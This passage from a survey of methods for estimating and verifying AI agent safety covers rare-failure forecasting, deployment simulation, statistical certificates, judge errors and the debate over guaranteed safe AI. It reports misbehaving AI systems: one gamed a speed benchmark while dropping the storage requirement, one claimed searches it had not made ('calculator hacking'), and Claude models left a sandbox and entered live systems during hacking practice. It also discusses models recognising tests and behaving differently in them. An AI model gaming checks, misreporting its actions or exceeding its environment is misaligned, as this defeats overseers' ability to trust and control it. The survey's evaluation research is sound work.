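where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, and a is negative. To forecast the worst case among n requests, they find the score that one request in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives

−ln rₙ = C · n^(−k)

where rₙ is the elicitation probability at that score, k is −1/a and C is e^(b/a). Each tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore multiplies the logarithm of the worst elicitation probability by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

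| Worst request in | log₁₀ of its chance of failure | Chance of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

If the model answered each of the 1,000 test requests once, it would probably not fail on any of them, but the forecast still indicates a risk of failure.

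Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another language model wrote 100,000 requests per substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model.

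The forecasts of the worst request, based on the ten highest scores, were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude). Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the ten-score method. Larger samples reduced the average error, to a factor of 16 to 29 with 1,000 requests, depending on the size of the deployment.

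The errors were uneven. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have missed by a typical factor of more than 2,000.

In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an answer counted as a failure if it contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, partly because the range was narrower. With 100 to 500 answers per request, the experiment could not measure rates much below 1 in 500.

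Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that a model fails at least once when it answers each request once. This chance can be high even if no single request is especially dangerous. When they used 1,000 requests to forecast for deployments of up to 500,000, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The extrapolation assumes that the highest scores follow the tail of a *Gumbel distribution*, one of three shapes that the maximum of many random values can approach. Jones and colleagues support this choice by analogy with how language models improve during training, and by how well the line fits. The extrapolation also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie in that tail, and that the deployed model receives the same kinds of requests as in the test.

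The backup agent's ten highest scores will probably not lie in the tail, even if the test jobs come from the right distribution. In a test of 1,000 jobs, there is a 90% chance that none contains a badly timed edit. If none does, the agent's chance of failure is zero in every test job, and a line fitted to the ten highest scores cannot predict that failure is almost certain in 1 job out of 10,000. The method works when the chance of failure rises gradually from one request to the next, but not when it depends on a single event that either occurs or doesn't.

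Angell and colleagues avoid the fixed harmful sentence by using their own estimates of r(x). If F(τ) is the share of requests whose chance of failure is at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. However, they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both parts. Forecasting for entirely new topics would be harder.

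### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) get realistic inputs more directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have a new model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because both the conversation and the answer are random draws, the method measures the overall rate P, not just one of its two factors.

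They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed, and compared their predictions with what the new models did after release. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the subset where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that have caused problems before, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%.

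The simulation's predicted rates were strongly correlated with the real ones and generally within a factor of two to five of them. However, many rates barely changed between models, and for GPT-5.4, assuming the same rates as for the previous model did about as well overall. But the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

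The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, and they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause. They calculate that if the two settings had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5.

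Real conversations also make it harder for the model to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

A simulation can be too small to contain a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. By the rule of three, even 1.3 million conversations without a failure would only put the rate below about 1 in 430,000. For new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues set their detection limit at about 1 in 33,000. They suggest using importance sampling, which would mean sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting the estimated rate, but they have not yet tested this.

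Because outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and 64% of the predictions about which of two models would behave better were correct. Even old public data therefore appear to be much more useful than no data for predicting common misbehaviour.

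### Statistical certificates

A *statistical certificate* is a bound on a rate that holds with a stated confidence under a stated distribution. The rule of three gives such a bound when no test fails. The *Clopper–Pearson bound* covers any number of failures. If k of n independent tests fail, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%. For 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.3% with no failures and about 1.05% with five.

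Isha Chaudhary and colleagues have applied such guarantees to bias in answers across distributions of related prompts, and Chengxiao Wang and colleagues have applied them to catastrophic answers across distributions of conversations. Eshra and colleagues, who cite both, note that such guarantees lack resolution for very rare failures.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to one step of an agent's work, choosing a tool from a list. Each certificate uses 1,000 trials under a stated distribution of tool lists, some of which contain misleading alternatives. The main result is an upper bound on how often the agent chooses correctly. A low value shows that the agent is unreliable under those conditions, but showing that it is safe would require a lower bound on the success rate.

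Failure bounds for single steps can be combined into a bound for a whole run, but the combined bound grows with the number of steps. If each of 20 steps has a failure rate of at most 0.3%, the chance of a failure somewhere in the run is at most 6%. This holds only if the certified distribution covers the situations the agent reaches at every step, including those it reaches after earlier mistakes. The 95% confidence applies to each bound separately, so 20 separate certificates each need a higher confidence level for all of them to hold together with 95% confidence.

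Solko-Breslin and colleagues apply the same bound to the components of an agent's monitor. An engineer runs a detector for confidential information on examples with known answers, counts the errors and calculates an upper bound on its error rate. The monitor combines these bounds over a sequence of tool calls. The result limits the risk from detector errors, but it doesn't estimate how often the language model will attempt a forbidden action.

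Another certificate, from *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), bounds the probability that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. Success can be the dangerous outcome, for example if the task is a cyberattack.

### Tool use over many steps

Most of this evidence comes from single answers. Angell and colleagues tested one-turn conversations, Wu and Hilton tested single tokens, and Eshra and colleagues tested single replies to meaningless prompts. Jones and colleagues studied power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, but they used multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks a dangerous answer may not take that action when it has tools.

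Angell and colleagues propose a formula for longer conversations but have not tested it. A run's weight would be the product of the weights of the model's answers. User messages would not affect the weight, because a simulated user responds in the same way to the target and to its less safe version. The same would be true of tool results. But the product can vary enormously when runs are long, as it does for controllers, and the estimate would depend on how well the simulated user matches real users.

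The main exception is a second experiment by Williams and colleagues, on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees used the coding agent Codex. A single run can contain hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so a language model simulated the tool results. It had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only versions of network services.

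This made simulated runs hard to tell from real ones. When another model was shown one of each side by side, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. Replaying GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself also gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 but don't compare them with its behaviour after release, so the method's accuracy for a new agent remains unknown.

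If a company replayed 120,000 of the backup agent's past jobs in this way with a new model, about 12 would contain a badly timed edit. That would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 30% if the new model has the same flaw. But the new model might make its backup earlier or later than the old one. The simulator would have to work out whether the colleague's edit came before or after the new backup, and a wrong guess could turn a failure into a clean run.

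## What each kind of evidence guarantees and where they disagree

The methods described so far can give results for the backup agent that seem to conflict but are all correct, because each method covers a different set of runs. A bounded model checker finds a lost file in three steps. A test of 3,000 random jobs will probably find no failure. An auditor that never tries a badly timed edit finds nothing, however many conversations it runs.

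| Method | Runs covered | If the search finds no violation | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded proof | every run of the model | the model has no violation | correct model, property and proof checker |
| Bounded model checking | every run of the model up to k steps | no violation within k steps | correct model, property and solver |
| Verification of one network decision | every input in a stated region | no forbidden output in that region | correct property and solver, same arithmetic as the deployed network |
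| Probabilistic model checking | every run of a Markov chain, weighted by probability | the chain's failure probability is 0 | correct states and transition probabilities |
| Random testing | the reference distribution | failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence | independent runs, distribution matches real use, reliable judge |
| Importance sampling and splitting | the reference distribution | no bound, unless the weights have a known limit | the sampling can reach every kind of failure |
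| Forecasting from the riskiest requests | a larger set of similar requests | a forecast, with no guarantee | risk rises gradually from one request to the next |
| Guided search in a simulator | only the runs it tried | no bound | realistic simulator |
| Tree search over an agent's outputs | runs above a probability threshold, if the search finishes | no single run above the threshold is a violation | fixed tool results, reliable judge |
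| Automated auditing | only the conversations it held | no bound | reliable judge, target behaves as in normal use |

A guided search that finds nothing does not by itself bound the failure rate, because its runs are not a random sample and the number of failures among the runs it skipped is unknown. In the steam condenser benchmark, for example, every tool except FReaK missed the violation. The simplest way to get a bound is to add random runs and apply the rule of three to them.

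*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) ranks ways of checking AI systems from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). It counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong. At level 8, the tester knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. It ranks automated search that adapts its test inputs (level 4) above randomly generated tests (level 3). Adaptive search is usually better at finding failures, but of the two, only random tests can bound a failure rate, so a higher level doesn't always mean a stronger claim.

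Results truly contradict each other when a proof rules out a run that happens in the real system. One of the proof's assumptions must be false, and the run helps to identify which. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) uses this idea in small puzzle environments. A program learns the rules by trying actions, writes them in the proof assistant Lean and proves which situations it can or can't reach. If the environment behaves differently, the mistake is in one of the written rules, not in the reasoning. This assumes that the proof checker is correct, but *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bug that let Lean accept a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

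In their review, Dantas and colleagues found no single method for language model agents that reliably catches unsafe plans, accepts all safe ones, scales to large systems, captures what the rules mean and leaves the agent useful. They also gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in a narrow area.

### Gaps that more searching does not close

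Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, distinguish three reasons why a program can pass its checks and still fail in use:

- An *evaluation gap* exists if the checks accept a program that breaks the stated requirements in the modelled environment.
- A *requirement gap* exists if the stated requirements differ from what people want.
- A *model gap* exists if the modelled environment differs from the real one.

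A search narrows the evaluation gap, and a proof closes it. Neither affects the requirement gap or the model gap.

In one example, an AI system had to speed up a program that stores values and returns them on request. The benchmark generated its values by a predictable method, so the AI system rewrote the program to store only the starting number and recalculate the values when needed. The program became about six times faster and passed every correctness test, although it no longer stored anything a user gave it. The requirements did not include storing arbitrary values, and the test environment contained only predictable ones, so a proof based on both would also have succeeded.

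The model gap can be hard to notice because a model may be right nearly all the time. An environment model in which colleagues never edit files describes 9,999 of the backup agent's 10,000 jobs correctly and misses every failure. Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and likewise concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe to plan with.

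Real tests have gone wrong in this way. Krentsel and colleagues cite a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models practised hacking in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. In three runs, or about 1 in 47,000, the models got online through a configuration mistake and entered the live systems of three organisations, which they treated as part of the exercise. An analysis that assumed the environment was isolated could not have found this failure, however deep it searched.

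Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include model error in a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a safety proof in the model is safe in the real world for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

For 1,000 steps, this is 99% if ε is 1 in 100,000, but only 37% if ε is 1 in 1,000. Although the proof is exact, applying it to the real system requires a statistical estimate of ε. By the rule of three, showing that ε is at most 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 observed steps without a mismatch.

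A property can fail to capture the harm even when the model is perfect. Mistral, for example, avoided drowning on the frozen lake by never crossing it. Krentsel and colleagues point out that people often discover what they want only when they see a system at work. A manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has paid one.

Real use can also drift from the reference distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has completed a million safe miles. If other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the record no longer describes the current risk. If an agent recognises tests and behaves differently in them, its test results don't describe the risk in real use even on the first day.

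These gaps can close completely when the task is narrow enough. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. There are 65,536 possible input pairs, and one short formula gives the correct answer for each. A proof then settles whether the circuit's logic adds correctly, but it doesn't cover the circuit's speed or whether it overheats. For more open-ended tasks, they recommend monitoring each important assumption after release. For example, the company with the backup agent could open a sample of archived copies every day to check that the disk still works.

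### What undecidability rules out

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. The same limit applies to checking whether a program follows a safety rule. For any program Q that can't touch the shared drive, we can write a new program that runs Q and then deletes a file with no backup. The new program breaks the backup rule if and only if Q stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program breaks the rule would therefore also solve Turing's problem, so no such checker can exist.

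Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can always finish and correctly decide whether a given program has it.

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. A practical checker can answer "don't know" in hard cases, or accept only programs written in a form it can analyse. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the theorem to argue that universal verification of AI safety is impossible. That is correct for a checker that must handle every possible program, but it leaves open whether somebody can verify a given agent.

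The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. For a system with n bits, a bounded check of up to 2ⁿ steps always gives an answer, but 2ⁿ can be enormous. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for 100,000 tokens of text can receive about 10^500,000 different full-length inputs, not counting the states of its tools.

Solvers don't have to list the states one by one, but no known method is fast on all systems described by logical formulas. Deciding whether such a system can reach a bad state is *PSPACE-complete*, which makes it at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

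*The Alignment Trap* (2025) uses limits of this kind to make the much stronger claim that no system can be both AI and safety-critical, since safety-critical engineering requires a complete list of failure modes. Worst-case difficulty doesn't support that claim, because Reluplex checked every input in large regions for the ACAS Xu networks, and engineers can often choose a design that is easy to verify, as with the repaired backup agent. The paper more reasonably advises developers to either limit a system to what they can verify or accept that some risk remains.

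### How judge errors distort the results

Suppose an agent fails in 1 run out of 10,000. The judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1 good run in 1,000. In a million runs, the result looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

Of the 1,090 flags, 90, or about 8%, are real failures. A tester who treats every flag as a failure would estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 900, eleven times the true rate.

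The tester can correct for this if the judge's error rates are known. Let f be the share of runs that the judge flags, a the share of failures it catches and b the share of good runs it wrongly flags. The true failure rate is then

(f − b) / (a − b) = (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0001

Small errors in b distort the corrected rate because f and b are almost equal. If the tester assumes b is 1 in 1,000 but the judge actually flags 1.1 good runs in 1,000, the corrected rate is more than twice the true rate. If the judge flags 0.9, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring b to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 runs that the tester already knows are good.

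A clean record is also weaker evidence when the judge misses failures. If the judge catches 90% of failures of every kind, 3,000 jobs without a flag put the failure rate below 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 1,000. That difference is small, but judges tend to miss some kinds of failure more than others. A judge that reads only the backup agent's notes will miss every outdated backup, so even a million unflagged jobs would not put an upper bound on the rate of that failure.

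Tests written by people also produce such errors. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software repair tasks, in which 7.8% of the solutions counted as correct failed the original developers' tests.

A guided search may produce a much higher share of false alarms than random tests, because it looks for the runs that the judge scores worst, and these include good runs that the judge scores wrongly.

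A second judge can remove many false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. An independent judge with the same error rates would confirm 81 of the 90 real failures and only one of the 1,000 false alarms. But two language models that read the same transcript may well misread it the same way. If the second judge repeated half the false alarms, only about 14% of the remaining flags would be real.

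Better evidence comes from outside the transcript. Testers can *replay* a flagged run by repeating its tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment to see whether the file really disappears. They can also restart the agent from the same situation to see whether it tends to repeat the mistake. Huo and colleagues note that current testing tools offer little support for controlling or recording the random parts of a run, so many replays don't reproduce the original conditions.

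An exact check of what the tools did replaces much of the judge's work. For the backup rule, a program can compare the archived copy with the original at the moment of deletion and record a violation if they differ. Huo and colleagues cite τ-bench and OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, as examples of tests that inspect the final state of the system as well as the agent's answer. Exact checks don't help with questions such as whether an email was misleading, where many different answers may be acceptable.

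At five minutes per run, people could check all 1,090 flagged runs in about 91 hours and would identify the 90 real failures. Finding the ten failures that the judge missed is much harder, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged runs has only a 1% chance of including any of them. Giving the judge constructed failures and counting how many it catches is more efficient, but this measures its performance only on the kinds of failure that somebody thought to construct.

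### Why retesting on the same cases invalidates a bound

If developers fix the failures they find and rerun the test on the same cases, a clean result no longer gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 separate flaws, each of which makes it fail 1 job in 500,000, for a total failure rate of 1 in 500. A test of 3,000 random jobs finds about six failures, almost always from different flaws. The company repairs them and repeats the same 3,000 jobs. All of them pass, so the rule of three seems to put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The true rate has only fallen to about 1 in 503, and the agent would have only a 0.3% chance of passing all of 3,000 new random jobs.

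Once developers have repaired an agent until it passes a set of tests, passing them doesn't show how often it fails on other jobs. The tests are still useful for checking that a repair worked and that later changes don't undo it.

Krentsel and colleagues recommend a final test on inputs that nobody used during development, which for language models includes training. Dantas and colleagues list benchmark contamination as a risk for the whole field.

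Even with new cases, the results can mislead if the company keeps testing until one set is clean. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random jobs. If the company makes an ineffective repair after each failed round and tests again on new jobs, the chance of at least one clean set in ten rounds is 40%. To keep the total chance of a wrong conclusion at 5%, the company can plan for ten rounds and allow a 0.5% chance of error in each. Each round then needs about 5,300 jobs.

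With proofs, by contrast, engineers can reuse the same property as often as they like, because each check covers every run of the model. They do have to check the system again after repairing it.

### What test coverage shows

Software testers often measure *coverage*, the share of a program that their tests have exercised. Full coverage can rule out some failures, but which ones depends on what the tester counts.

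The three-bit backup model has four states that break no rule: no backup, current backup, outdated backup and safely deleted. Two tests can visit all four. One makes a backup and then edits the file, and the other makes a backup and then deletes the file. Neither test deletes a file with an outdated backup, so the agent passes both. Counting the steps tested between states would show that this deletion is missing.

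*Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test has activated. In the two-neuron boat controller, which outputs the absolute value of x, x = 0.5 activates one neuron and x = −0.5 activates the other, so these two tests reach 100% coverage. If the rudder signal had to stay below 0.9, the controller would pass both tests and still break the rule at x = 0.95. An SMT solver would find that violation.

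Testers can also cover combinations of conditions. In the backup example, nine well-chosen sequences out of the 27 can include every pair of events in every pair of slots. But the failure requires three particular events in order, and a set of nine chosen at random from those that cover every pair has a 1 in 3 chance of including that sequence.

If the tests include every combination of t conditions and all pass, they guarantee that no combination of t or fewer of those conditions always causes a failure. But the list of conditions has to be complete, and the tests can still miss intermittent failures, which matter for language models.

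Huo and colleagues suggest measuring how well tests cover an agent's tool sequences, memory contents and effects on the environment, because code coverage, the share of program code that tests run, reveals little about an agent's decisions. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests concerned requirements such as security, speed or resilience. A project can therefore have high code coverage but few tests of its safety rules.

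Testers can use coverage to estimate how likely a future run is to show a new pattern if the tests are random draws from the reference distribution. I. J. Good, building on work by Turing, estimated this chance as roughly the number of patterns seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 3,000 jobs produced 15 tool sequences that occurred only once, about 0.5% of future jobs will contain a new sequence. This measure would still miss the backup agent's failure, because the agent makes the same tool calls whether or not a colleague has edited the file, and the testers have already seen that sequence many times.

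### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests and estimates will not be enough for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the specification holds in the world model or bounds the probability of a violation. A simpler program, the *gatekeeper*, can check each plan or piece of software before it has any effect, so developers don't need a proof about the language model's weights.

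The strongest argument that advocates of proof make concerns opponents that adapt. A random test bounds the failure rate for inputs like those in the test, but an attacker looks for the worst input, and a deceptive AI system might recognise the test and behave well until it ends. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof covers every input that its mathematical model allows, regardless of who chooses it or why.

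Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they could not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Dickson considers the most serious threats from AI even harder to model. For example, a precise prediction of what a new virus does to a person would have to cover trillions of human cells over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell.

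In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, objects more generally that a proof relative to a world model still requires someone to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort analysing the threats directly. He is also sceptical of using AI only as a tool that answers well-defined questions, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that action out.

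Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that a model can support a proof without being precise, as long as it allows everything that could really happen. To show that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, engineers don't need to predict its exact value. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, which would avoid simulating a whole body. Such a check would also reject some useful gene therapies. If measurements after release contradict the model, a monitor can switch to a simpler backup system.

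Model checkers use the same kind of abstraction. It is unclear whether anyone can build a model of a serious threat that covers every real possibility without causing nearly everything to be rejected as unsafe.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but powerful general AI when they argue that it is necessary. Ammann concedes part of this. He excludes chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation, and recommends the method for areas such as electricity grids and supply chains. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, responds that complex systems without a safety proof are probably unsafe and that powerful AI will find their weaknesses. For machines that make DNA, he proposes a gatekeeper that allows only sequences on a list approved by experts, which is much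 easier than predicting what an unknown sequence does.

Since then, AI has made proofs much easier to produce, as the advocates expected. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that success rates for automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in one year. When AI had to write both a program and its proof, it succeeded in 82% of cases in the programming language Dafny but only 27% in Lean. Anthropic's proofs for 123 software libraries followed in October 2026. These results concern software, so they don't address Dickson's objection about the physical world.

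The largest programme based on the proposal has changed its plans. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds the programme, called Safeguarded AI, and Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models were improving so quickly that training specialised models for verification no longer seemed worthwhile. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million intended for that work to verification tools, starting with cybersecurity. It also describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before.

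In a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple says he still considers the approach technically feasible, but too late to be the main protection against dangerous AI. He estimates that 5% to 12% of economic output comes from tasks that people could specify precisely enough to allow only one correct answer. A confined AI system doing such a task would have no room to hide anything harmful in its answer. He expects the first useful tools for modelling physical systems at the end of 2027.

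The two sides now agree more than they did in 2024 about where the difficulty lies. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which is close to Hatfield-Dodds's point that the problem moves into the model. They still disagree about whether this shift helps. Ammann's view is that other people can inspect and correct an assumption once it is written down. Hatfield-Dodds has asked for a working demonstration.
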